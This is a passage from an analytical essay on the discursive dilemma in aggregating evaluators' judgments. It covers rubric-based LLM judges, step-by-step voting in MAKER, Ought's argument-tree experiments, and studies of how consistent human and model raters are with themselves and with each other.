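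The alternative is to vote on whole answer sets. Each evaluator submits his answers to *p*, *q* and "send?" as one set, and the set with the most support wins. The winner is always a set that some evaluator submitted, so it's consistent whenever his answers are.

Most evaluators may still disagree with the winner's conclusion. Suppose a letter has ten premises and each evaluator independently accepts each one with a probability of 90%. In a large panel, the package with ten yeses and "send" gets about 35% of the votes. No other package gets more than 4%, because the remaining votes are split among many combinations of answers. "Send" therefore wins, even though about 65% of the evaluators would hold the letter back.

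Voting on whole packages also takes more computation as the packages get longer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) therefore had their system, MAKER, vote on one step at a time. MAKER solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system calls a small language model repeatedly until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It completed the puzzle without an error.

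Such a small lead is enough. If a call is wrong one time in a thousand, and all the wrong calls give the same answer, that answer wins the vote only about once in a billion moves. If each call had to produce a long run of moves, two calls would seldom produce the same run, and the number of calls needed for a vote would grow exponentially with the length of the run.

A million separate votes might seem like a perfect opportunity for majorities to contradict one another. Several features of the puzzle prevent it:

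- Every call receives the same strategy, so each position has only one correct next move. The method needs the correct answer to be more likely than any wrong one.
- Each call starts from the position that won the previous vote, whatever that call would have chosen there.
- The vote is on a small package, consisting of the move and the position it leads to. One majority can't choose a move while a different majority chooses a position that doesn't follow from it.

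Christiano had worried about the second point. When a task has several steps, three agents may each have a different plan, and a vote on the first step commits the group to one agent's plan. If that agent later fails, the others don't know how to continue. He thought the agents would need to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. In the puzzle, the arrangement of the disks and the fixed strategy already provide such a plan. The clinic's evaluators have no equivalent for *q*, because they don't share a strategy for weighing an old request against a new question.

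Another approach pools whole outputs without requiring exact matches. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes access to several models, some of which may be unsafe. The algorithm picks a model at random, samples an output from it, and checks how likely each model was to produce that output. With three models, of which at least two are safe, it accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all three. This probability is one if all three models were equally likely to produce the output, and zero if only one model could have produced it, because the two lowest likelihoods are then zero. If the algorithm accepts nothing in *R* tries, it abstains.

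For any definition of unsafe, the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average for the two safest models. Since the algorithm only returns complete outputs that one of the models wrote, it can't combine consistent sets of answers into a contradictory one. But it may return nothing, because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, even harmless language models may overlap very little. It also doesn't solve the problem in Christiano's example. If three models all choose evenly among the same 99 good answers and one bad answer, they agree perfectly, and the bad answer still comes out 1% of the time.

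### One model trained on many raters' answers

A scheme can avoid all voting and still pool verdicts when it trains a model. Suppose the clinic employs a large group of raters whose views on one kind of letter divide as follows:

| Share of raters | *p* | *q* | Send? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | yes | yes | yes |
| 40% | yes | no | no |
| 40% | no | yes | no |
| **Share answering yes** | **60%** | **60%** | **20%** |

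A model that learns to predict the raters' labels will learn the frequencies in the bottom row. If it then outputs the more likely answer to each question, it will output yes to *p*, yes to *q*, and no to sending the letter, so a single model will have the same inconsistency as the group.

This can happen even if the raters never met as a panel. The clinic may have sent each letter to one rater and asked him one question about it. The model's three answers conflict because the raters disagreed, but someone who saw only the answers would think the model was simply incoherent, since it gave all three.

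What the model does depends on how it turns frequencies into answers and on whether it can see the answers it has already given:

| How the model answers | What it says |
| --- | --- |
| The likelier answer, each question in isolation | yes, yes, no every time |
| A random answer at the learned frequencies, each question in isolation | contradictory answers 42% of the time |
| The likelier answer, with earlier answers in view, *p* first | yes, no, no |
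| The likelier answer, with earlier answers in view, *q* first | no to *p*, yes to *q*, no |
| A random answer at the learned frequencies, with earlier answers in view | one of the three judgment sets, 20%, 40% or 40% of the time |

Random answers in isolation reduce the original contradiction to 29% of cases. In another 13%, the model would send the letter after rejecting at least one premise, a new contradiction that no majority vote on these questions could produce.

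When the model is given its earlier answers, it can learn that only a third of the 60% of raters who accept *p* also accept *q*, so after a yes to *p* the more likely answer to *q* is no. Its answers are then consistent, but the reason for holding the letter back depends on which question comes first. This requires training data that keeps each rater's answers together. If the clinic collects every answer from a different rater, the data will contain no examples of what someone who accepts *p* thinks about *q*.

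In their experiments on iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues removed the part of the network that would have let questions in the same batch influence one another, because they thought the questions should be independent. This suited their puzzles, where each question had one right answer.

Their training method can partly undo the damage, because the label for "send?" comes from an overseer who consults the model about *p* and *q*. Suppose he follows the clinic's rule. If the model gives him the likelier answer to each, he gets two yeses and says yes, so the model learns to say yes to all three questions. Its answers are then consistent, though it would send a letter that 80% of the raters would refuse. If the model instead samples its answers at the learned frequencies, he gets two yeses only 36% of the time. The model then learns that "send" is the right answer 36% of the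 time, and when it later reports the likelier answer to each question, it again answers yes, yes, no. Christiano and colleagues also point out that the trained model doesn't have to solve a problem the way the overseer divided it, so it may not derive its answer about the letter from its answers about the premises.

Companies more often train language models on comparisons between responses than on yes-or-no labels. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe the basic version of this method, in which one evaluator ranks the responses to each prompt and all the rankings train one preference model. They consider this an opaque or flawed way to aggregate preferences when the evaluators differ. They propose giving each prompt to a jury and combining the jurors' rankings by an explicit rule before any training.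 They also mention List and Pettit's result as an example of what can go wrong when people pool judgments naively. The dilemma can still arise under an explicit rule, but this approach leaves a record of each juror's view.

The implicit rule may differ from a majority vote. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, analyses direct preference optimisation, a popular way of training directly on comparisons. Under ideal conditions, this method favours each response according to how often a random rater would prefer it to another response from the starting model. This is close to the Borda count, an election method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival the voter ranks lower. The result depends on which pairs of responses the raters see and on who the raters are, so a company that oversamples long or controversial responses changes the voting rule without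 meaning to.

If raters compare whole letters, they pool only their conclusions, so there are no premises for those conclusions to conflict with. The dilemma becomes possible when a company trains on each criterion separately. According to *Aggregation*, this is legitimate if what a rater wants on one criterion doesn't depend on the others, but even then, voting criterion by criterion can produce an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative. The three workers who owned their company were in a similar position.

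Averaging protects against occasional mistakes. Christiano noted that if an overseer errs 1% of the time, the reward for an action changes by only about 0.01, which won't make a terrible action attractive. But a 60–40 split among raters is too large for averaging to make negligible.

### Different evaluators for different parts

Some schemes give different parts of a task to different people and never ask two of them the same question. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, an early example from OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of summaries, until it had summarised the whole book. Human labelers worked on single nodes of this tree of summaries, either writing a summary or choosing the better of two. A second labeler often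 commented on the first one's work for quality control, but did not vote on it.

Each labeler judged a summary only against the text the model had received. Higher in the tree, that text was itself made of summaries, so a labeler could approve a faithful summary of something false. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Mistakes like this accumulated, and summaries of whole books got markedly lower ratings than those of any single part. An HCH tree can also have this missing-context fault, which can occur even when the labelers agree.

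Labels from every level of the tree trained the same reward model, so the training data combined the labelers' conflicting judgments. Each labeler decided how to weigh coverage, accuracy and coherence when choosing between two summaries. Wu and colleagues also let each labeler decide how much it mattered that a summary described larger themes instead of listing events. The reward model therefore pooled only overall verdicts. Because it received no separate verdicts on the criteria, there were no majorities on the premises to contradict a majority on the conclusion.

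In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) divide the work by expertise to measure how often an AI system answers difficult multiple-choice questions correctly when no single expert knows all the answers. Each question goes to one randomly chosen specialist, who is responsible for one option and says only whether that option is right. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing the diagnosis.

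Nobody votes on any question, but the scheme does pool results across questions. Suppose there are four options, and on the questions where the specialist ruled one out, the AI system avoided that option 90% of the time. A system that knows nothing would already avoid it by luck two thirds or more of the time, so the raw figure needs a correction. With *K* options and a share *r* of avoided options, the estimated accuracy is

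(*K* − 1) × *r* − (*K* − 2) = 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so at this accuracy the estimate needs almost four times as many answers as it would if experts could name the right option.

The scheme avoids a version of the dilemma by asking only one specialist about each question. If it asked all of them about the same patient, the cardiologist might suspect cancer and the oncologist heart disease. Each would reject the diagnosis from his own field, and if the other specialists did the same, the pooled answers would rule out every option, although every specialist believed that one of them was right. A single answer has no others to contradict, but if it is wrong, the accuracy estimate is wrong too.

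### Rubrics

Many recent schemes divide a judgment by criterion. They give a language model a rubric, a list of things a good response should do, and use the model's verdicts to score another model's responses. The clinic's two premises would make a short rubric.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares two ways of using a rubric. In the first, a model judges each criterion independently and a formula adds up the weighted verdicts. In the second, the judge receives all the criteria at once and returns a single score. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), one judge sees the whole rubric but returns a separate score for each criterion, and the program adds up the scores. None of these methods combines different judges' verdicts on the same criterion.

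Other schemes do combine verdicts. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software that can give every criterion to every judge in a separate call, so three judges and ten criteria take 30 calls. The software then combines the judges' votes on each criterion by simple majority or another rule the user selects. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) pools the scores of several judges, gives more weight to the confident ones, and leaves out of training any response on which the judges disagree strongly. With a plain average instead, the group did no better than the best single judge.

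| Scheme | Who judges what | What the scheme pools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability amplification | Three agents consider each question | Approvals, one question at a time |
| MAKER (Meyerson and colleagues) | Several model calls answer each step | Votes on each step's exact answer |
| Book summaries (Wu and colleagues) | One labeler judges one node | Labels from all nodes, in one reward model |
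| Partitioned supervision (Yin and colleagues) | One specialist judges one option | Results across questions, in one estimate |
| *Rubrics as Rewards*, first method | A model judges each criterion independently | Nothing across judges |
| *Rubrics as Rewards*, second method | One judge sees every criterion and gives one score | Nothing across judges |
| *Rubric-Grounded RL* | One judge scores every criterion together | Nothing across judges |
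| Autorubric with several judges (Rao and Callison-Burch) | Every judge judges every criterion, in separate calls | Votes on each criterion |
| Judge ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Several judges score each response | Scores, weighted by confidence |

Autorubric comes closest to the clinic's original panel when it uses several judges and simple majorities, though Rao and Callison-Burch used a single judge in most of their tests. Suppose the clinic's three evaluators are the judges, and *p* and *q* count equally towards a score between 0 and 1. Each criterion passes two to one, so the letter scores 1. Evaluator 1 would have given it 1 and the other two would each have given it 0.5, for an average of 0.67.

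No judgment here strictly contradicts another, because a score isn't a yes-or-no conclusion. The contradiction returns if the rubric includes "may this reply be sent?" as a third criterion, or if the clinic sends only letters with a perfect score. Averaging the judges' verdicts on each criterion without rounding would avoid the gap, but only because the score is a sum. Adding the averages then gives the same total as averaging the sums. But a sum can't express the clinic's rule that both premises must hold. As *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) notes, different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. An accurate letter that ignores the man's wishes and an inaccurate one that respects them would both score 0.5.

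Rao and Callison-Burch's software puts each criterion in its own call to reduce halo effects, in which a judge's general impression of a response influences the verdict on every part of it. Separate calls probably make the verdicts more accurate. But judges who answer from an overall impression are less likely to produce the dilemma, as the earlier figures for dependent answers showed, so a scheme that successfully separates the criteria may produce it more often.

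Long rubrics also let the dilemma arise with little disagreement. One benchmark that Rao and Callison-Burch use has about 14 criteria per question. If a response had to meet all of them, an average dissent rate of just over 3.5% per criterion could be enough, as long as different judges dissented on different criteria.

A judge in Autorubric can also answer that it can't assess a criterion. This is useful at a node that lacks context, such as one that never received the man's old request. But in most of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the software then skips the criterion, so it would score the clinic's letter on accuracy alone.

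Some schemes use the judge's probability that a criterion holds instead of a yes-or-no verdict, which in principle preserves small doubts. But *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports that confident judgments end up close to 0 or 1, so the scores behave almost like yes-or-no verdicts.

Liu and colleagues leave out responses on which the judges disagree. This should catch some cases of the dilemma, since it can't arise without disagreement, but how many depends on what the scheme measures. In the earlier example of 100 evaluators and ten premises, a different six people reject each premise. If they score the letter by the share of premises it meets, 40 give it 1 and 60 give it 0.9. Those scores are so close that a filter comparing them would keep the letter, although 60 of the 100 evaluators would refuse to send it.

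## How much do real evaluators disagree with themselves and with each other?

Software such as Autorubric can pool verdicts criterion by criterion, but this produces the discursive dilemma only if the evaluators dissent often enough and on different premises. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021), a theoretical paper, calls it unclear whether the problem matters much in practice. Direct evidence would be complete judgment sets from several evaluators on many cases, which studies of evaluators seldom collect. They more commonly measure how often two verdicts on the same question differ, and we can use that to work out when the dilemma is possible.

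### Ought's argument trees

The closest test with people comes from Ought, a research organisation that studied whether a group can do complex thinking when each member sees only a small part of the task. In January 2020 it published an experiment on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film has progressive views on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims and short quotations from the review, and another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

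The judges had not read the review, and each judgment concerned a single step. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Ought analysed 49 trees, each in three versions of different depth. The largest trees had 4.2 steps on average. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on the trees, with at least four judges per step.

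Ought accepted a tree only if every step passed. Two settings determined whether a step passed. The first was the percentile used to pick one credence from the range the judges gave. The 50th percentile is the middle judge's credence, and the 1st is practically the most sceptical judge's. The second setting was the threshold that this credence had to exceed.

The procedure resembles the clinic's rule that every premise must hold, except that Ought's judges could also dispute whether the main claim followed from its subclaims. The clinic's evaluators all accept that a letter may go out if it is accurate and respectful.

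| What the judges saw | Settings | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 72nd percentile, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 30th percentile, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a tree with subclaims | 1st percentile, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

An accuracy of 69% is a modest success, since rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The figure is also inflated, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the judgments, aiming to accept few false claims. Other settings were less accurate on the same trees, with 59% for the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and 55% for the middle judge and a threshold of 75%.

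The results depend heavily on the settings because the judges disagreed so much. For many steps, some judges thought the claim likely and others thought it unlikely on the same evidence. Their average credence was usually above 50%, even for false claims. The best setting worked because one very sceptical judge was enough to fail a step. Each of the largest trees received about 32 judgments, and 38 of the 49 trees had at least one credence of 23% or lower. Fourteen of those 38 were arguments for true claims.

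We can also roughly estimate the dissent rates. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the procedure rejected half of the true claims. It rejects a claim only if at least a quarter of the judges gave some step in the tree a credence of 50% or lower. If most judges still accepted that step, it provides half of the total dissent that the dilemma requires. The other steps would have to provide the rest, which seems easily possible in trees with about four steps.

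But we can't tell from Ought's data whether the dilemma occurred. No judge evaluated all the steps of a tree and then the claim itself, so we don't know whether the judges who doubted one step would also have doubted the others. If the same quarter of judges would have doubted every step, the majority's answers would have been consistent.

Some errors had nothing to do with dissent. Ought examined nine false claims that the procedure had accepted, and in eight of them the judges didn't notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The judges saw quotations in which the activists were called "kids" and "brats", but not the part of the review that mentioned that one was a college graduate. Additional judges would probably have made the same mistake, as would additional copies of Hugh at a node that lacks the patient's old request.

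Ought hoped to continue with larger trees. Wei Dai commented on Owain_Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the results didn't seem very conclusive and that he couldn't find any later ones.

### From disagreement to dissent

The condition for the dilemma uses dissent rates, but most studies report how often two verdicts on the same case differ. If a share *d* of evaluators dissents, two evaluators picked at random differ with probability

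*D* = 2*d*(1 − *d*).

With 10% dissent, for example, two evaluators differ 18% of the time. Studies average *D* over many cases, and different patterns of dissent can produce the same average. If dissent is equally common in every case, an average *D* of 18% means 10% dissent. If some cases are unanimous and the rest split evenly, it means 18% dissent on average. All other patterns give average dissent rates between these two, so *D* gives a range for the average dissent rate.

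The formula also works for one evaluator who judges the same case repeatedly. The dissent rate is then the share of times he departs from his usual answer, and it matters when a scheme pools his answers from several occasions.

### People who judge the same case twice

Fingerprint examiners are a reasonable comparison for the clinic's evaluators because they rely on expertise rather than a numerical standard. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners about seven months after a first test. Each examiner compared 25 pairs of prints from the first test again, without being told that they were repeats. Examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions that two prints matched and about 90% of their decisions that they didn't. Most of the decisions that changed became "inconclusive".

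Before comparing prints, an examiner also has to decide whether a print from a crime scene is clear enough to identify someone. The examiners in the first test had disagreed about this for 197 of the prints. On those prints, two different examiners disagreed 24.8% of the time, and an examiner disagreed with his own earlier answer 16.7% of the time, about two thirds as often.

This is bad news for the idea that copies of one person will agree. If copies of an examiner varied as much as he does from one occasion to another, using them instead of different examiners would remove only about a third of the disagreement. The long interval doesn't explain much of the variation either. When examiners happened to see the same print twice within days, they repeated their decision 92.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% after seven months. (Both figures include prints on which everyone agreed.)

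People tend to repeat their own mistakes. Ulery and colleagues retested 226 cases in which a fingerprint examiner had wrongly decided that two prints came from different fingers. The examiners repeated the mistake in 30% of these cases, and the researchers estimate that a different examiner would have made it in 19%. A second opinion is therefore more likely to correct an error if it comes from someone else.

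Premise *q*, about the patient's wishes, is closer to a moral judgment. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". They answered again six to eight days later, with the characters renamed to make participants less likely to remember the stories.

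On average, 14% of participants moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Those who switched sides moved by 3.6 points on average, so most of them weren't simply close to the midpoint both times. By the conversion above, a person would go against his own usual answer about 8–14% of the time.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that such changes need not worry us if people have reasons for them, perhaps because they thought or talked about the question in the meantime. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses a design that could help separate reasoned changes from noise. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and six of the choices were repeated both within each session and across sessions. A participant who gives two different answers to the same choice within an hour is probably unsure or inattentive. If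 his answers are steady within each session but differ between sessions, he may have changed his mind.

An evaluator's scores sometimes agree more with a colleague's than with his own earlier ones. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes annotators who scored how subjective texts were and later rescored 250 of them, including some on which they had first disagreed widely. Their first scores correlated only weakly with each other. The second time, the correlation between two annotators was 0.68, higher than either annotator's correlation with his own first scores (0.58 and 0.42). They seem to have converged on a shared understanding of the scale.

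Evaluators can also be consistent with themselves but disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated on a five-point scale how similar two texts were. When they saw a pair again much later, in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. But different annotators agreed poorly with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. Judging meaning leaves more room for interpretation, as premise *q* does at the clinic.

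When evaluators each give the same answers from day to day but disagree with one another, a clinic that pools their answers can still run into the discursive dilemma. Pooling one such evaluator's answers from several days won't cause it.

### One model, asked again

A language model can give different verdicts on the same prompt because it usually samples its words partly at random, even though nothing in the model changes between calls.

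Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models repeat the same evaluations three times with identical prompts and settings. The simplest task was to decide whether a summary was factually consistent with an article. The models' self-agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. Researchers commonly want at least 0.8. On a harder task, where the judge had to pick the better of two conversations or declare a tie, the best model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time, so at least 13% of its verdicts differed from its most common verdict for the same pair.

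These models are well behind current ones, and some later results are better. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a model judged whether pieces of reasoning contained false premises and whether their conclusions followed. When it judged 200 of them again, it gave the same answer about premises 92.0% of the time and about conclusions 89.5% of the time. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compare pairs of research ideas in both orders. On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, Sol kept its verdict at least 89.0% of the time and Opus at least 80.3%. On significance and clarity, Opus kept its verdict only 72% to 76% of the time.

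Averaging makes verdicts more reliable when they are scores. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. A single score had a reliability of 0.75, so about a quarter of the variation in scores was noise rather than real differences between solutions. Averaging the five scores raised the reliability to 0.94.

Voting over several runs helps a little with yes-or-no verdicts. On the task with summaries, a majority vote over three runs made Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run. Turning off random word choice made each model's answers fixed but slightly less accurate than the average single run. A designer who wants accuracy therefore has a reason to take a vote over several runs.

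If he takes a separate vote on each premise and on the conclusion, the votes have the same structure as the verdicts of the evaluator who judged the clinic's letter on three different days. Answers that never varied would rule out that kind of dilemma, but a model can repeat a wrong verdict every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore reports separately how often two small models repeat their scores and how well those scores match human ratings.

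### Related questions, asked separately

Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't show whether its answers to different questions are consistent with each other. If they aren't, the model contradicts itself even when no answers are pooled.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tests whether LLM judges agree with themselves by asking for the same judgment in two forms. The judge scores two answers separately, twice each, and the researchers average each answer's scores. The judge also compares the two answers directly. A coherent judge should prefer the answer it scored higher, but many models often prefer the other one. GPT-5-Chat was more consistent than most, though it did poorly on the harder set of questions. The paper suggests that models lack a well-calibrated scale for scoring an answer in isolation, whereas a direct comparison gives them a reference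 point.

*CAPE* (2025) asked models to rate how well statements about personality described them. The statements included 38 pairs with nearly the same meaning and 73 pairs that contradicted each other, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models gave similar ratings to similar statements, but often failed to give opposite ratings to contradictory ones.

Evaluators may tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that a question beginning "Is it not correct that…" can make a model more likely to agree with the person asking. To avoid this, the paper pairs neutral questions that begin "Is it true that…" and "Is it false that…".

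The clinic could run into this problem if it asked a model, in three separate calls, whether the letter is accurate, whether it respects the patient's wishes and whether the clinic should hold it back. A model that leans towards "yes" might answer yes to all three. The record would then look like the majority row of the clinic's panel, even though no evaluators had disagreed.

None of these tests used premises and a conclusion connected by a rule, so they don't measure how often a model would contradict the clinic's rule. But they show that we can't assume every model call supplies the consistent judgment set that the discursive dilemma requires.

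### Panels of different models

Most designers who use several judges choose different models, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct.

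On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the individual models were wrong 28–36% of the time. If their errors had been independent, apart from some pairs being harder than others, a majority of the nine should have been right about 94% of the time. The majority was actually right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 67.5% for the average model and 71.8% for the best one. On two other sets, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

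The panel did so badly because the models made mistakes on the same pairs. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli expresses this as a number of *effective votes*, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information. If *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the average correlation between two judges' errors, then

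effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.39, the judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. By the same formula, ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the data set.

Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent correlated errors. The two models whose errors were most strongly correlated were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Part of the correlation might come from pairs on which the most common human label isn't correct, but the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

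*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports somewhat more, 3.5 effective votes, for a panel of ten open models. Differences in model family, prompt style and training seed didn't eliminate shared errors in that panel either.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, got a similar result with small models that checked solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems against a reference answer. They formed every possible jury of three from the five best judges. The ten juries were right 88.8% to 89.6% of the time. The best jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points and required three times as many judgments. Letting three judges debate lowered accuracy, and no debating group did as well as its strongest member alone.

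Laddha and colleagues also tried to change judges' verdicts by telling them to be strict, lenient, concerned with safety and so on. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient lowered its accuracy by ten points. But when Qwen3-14B answered without lengthy reasoning, its accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points across six such instructions. Its individual verdicts may have changed more than that, but such instructions don't seem a promising way to vary a strong judge's verdicts.

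Son, Ko and colleagues reported the same pattern earlier, in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024). They found that a vote among several large models was still less accurate than GPT-4o alone, and attributed this to how similar the models' judgments were.

Better ways of combining verdicts may recover some of the loss. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give more weight to more accurate models, and estimate that accuracy from how the models' answers correlate. Their methods consistently beat simple majorities in their tests. Kohli is more pessimistic, because the reliable methods he tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. The two results can both be right, since a method can beat a simple majority and still fall far short of what independent judges would achieve. Ai and colleagues' proof that their weights are optimal also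 assumes that, once we know the correct answer, the models' answers are independent, which is what Kohli's data contradict. (They extend the theory to cases without this assumption.)

### Shared errors have two effects

When judges make the same mistakes, a vote corrects fewer of them. But shared errors also make the dilemma rarer, because it arises only when judges dissent on different premises. In Kohli's panel, the average judge was wrong about 32% of the time. If two such judges erred independently, one would be right and the other wrong on about 44% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, this falls to about 27%.

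We can estimate both effects with the earlier model in which all three evaluators adopt a common answer to a premise with probability *s* and otherwise judge independently. In that model, *s* equals the correlation between two evaluators' answers. If we set it to Kohli's 0.39, we get these results for a panel of three:

| | Independent judges | Correlation of 0.39 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of a majority vote, if each judge is right two thirds of the time | 74.1% | 71.2% |
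| Chance of the dilemma: two premises, each judge accepts ⅔ | 13.2% | 4.9% |
| Chance of the dilemma: two premises, each judge accepts 90% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Chance of the dilemma: ten premises, each judge accepts 90% | 47.3% | 20.7% |

With two premises, the correlation cuts the risk of the dilemma by almost two thirds, because the judges have to split on both premises and each split is rarer. It also removes about 40% of the clinic's gain from using three judges instead of one. So a low risk of the dilemma may only mean that the clinic is paying for three judges who mostly give the same answers.

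With ten premises, the risk falls by more than half but still affects about one letter in five. The judges share an answer on about four of the ten premises and judge the other six independently, so different judges still have many chances to dissent.

These figures are only a rough guide. Kohli measured correlations on pairs of sentences, and judges may be more or less alike when they read letters to patients. The model also assumes that a judge's answers to different premises are unrelated.

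Human panels would probably disagree more than panels of models. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two people comparing the same research ideas gave exactly the same verdict 44% of the time, while the two models did so 82% of the time. When people and models differed, it was often because one side declared a tie, not because they preferred opposite ideas. If the same is true when people differ from each other, they preferred opposite ideas less often than the 44% figure suggests.

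### Two premises and ten

For the dilemma to be possible, the average dissent rate has to exceed 25% with two premises and 5% with ten. The measured rates compare as follows:

| Evaluators and task | Two verdicts differ | Average dissent rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different examiners, disputed fingerprints (Ulery and colleagues) | 24.8% | 15–25% |
| One examiner seven months apart, same prints (Ulery and colleagues) | 16.7% | 9–17% |
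| One person a week apart, moral dilemmas (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | 14% | 8–14% |
| Different models, pairs of sentences (Kohli) | about 27% | 16–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the order reversed, three criteria (*Distill, Debate, Discover*) | at most 11% | at most 11% |
| One model, "does the conclusion follow?" (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*) | 10.5% | 6–11% |
| One model, "are there false premises?" (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*) | 8.0% | 4–8% |

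With two premises, the dilemma can arise only if dissent averages more than 25% across the premises, and typical dissent is lower. Only Kohli's panel could exceed that threshold, and only at the top of its range. Single evaluators change their minds much less often than that, so a clinic that pools several calls to one model on a two-premise letter would usually not face the dilemma.

But these are averages, and some premises attract far more dissent than others. Suppose nobody dissents on half of all premises, and 40% of evaluators dissent on the other half. The average is then only 20%, but if the two kinds of premise occur independently, a quarter of letters have 40% dissent on both premises and can produce the dilemma. Disagreement about fingerprints is similarly uneven. Of 252 prints that Ulery and colleagues retested with at least three examiners, 107 had received a unanimous answer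 the first time, and on retest examiners changed their minds about only three of those. Nearly all the disagreement concerned the remaining prints.

With ten premises, almost every rate in the table is high enough for the dilemma to arise. If one person goes against their own usual answer 8–14% of the time on each premise, the ten dissent rates add up to 80–140%, well above the 50% that the dilemma requires, so it can arise even with a single evaluator. The most consistent model in the table, at 4–8%, would be close to the limit, with a total of 40–80%.

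Whether the dilemma occurs then depends on whether the dissent comes from the same evaluators, or the same occasions, each time. The fingerprint study gives some reason to think it partly does. Some examiners made a disproportionate share of the mistakes in which two matching prints were judged to come from different fingers. If some of the clinic's evaluators are strict in this way, they will reject several premises of the same letter, and their dissent will overlap. Kohli's models were more evenly matched, with error rates between 28% and 36%, so no single model dissented habitually. On a letter with ten premises, a panel like that might well have a different dissenter on each disputed premise, which is the pattern the dilemma needs.

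## What prevents the dilemma, and what does each remedy cost?

A clinic can often ignore the dilemma when its letters must meet two conditions, but probably not when they must meet ten. It can then protect itself in several ways, but the impossibility theorem implies that each requires giving something up, usually something the clinic wanted from a panel, such as the evaluators' separate knowledge or a definite answer to every question.

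### One overseer for every premise

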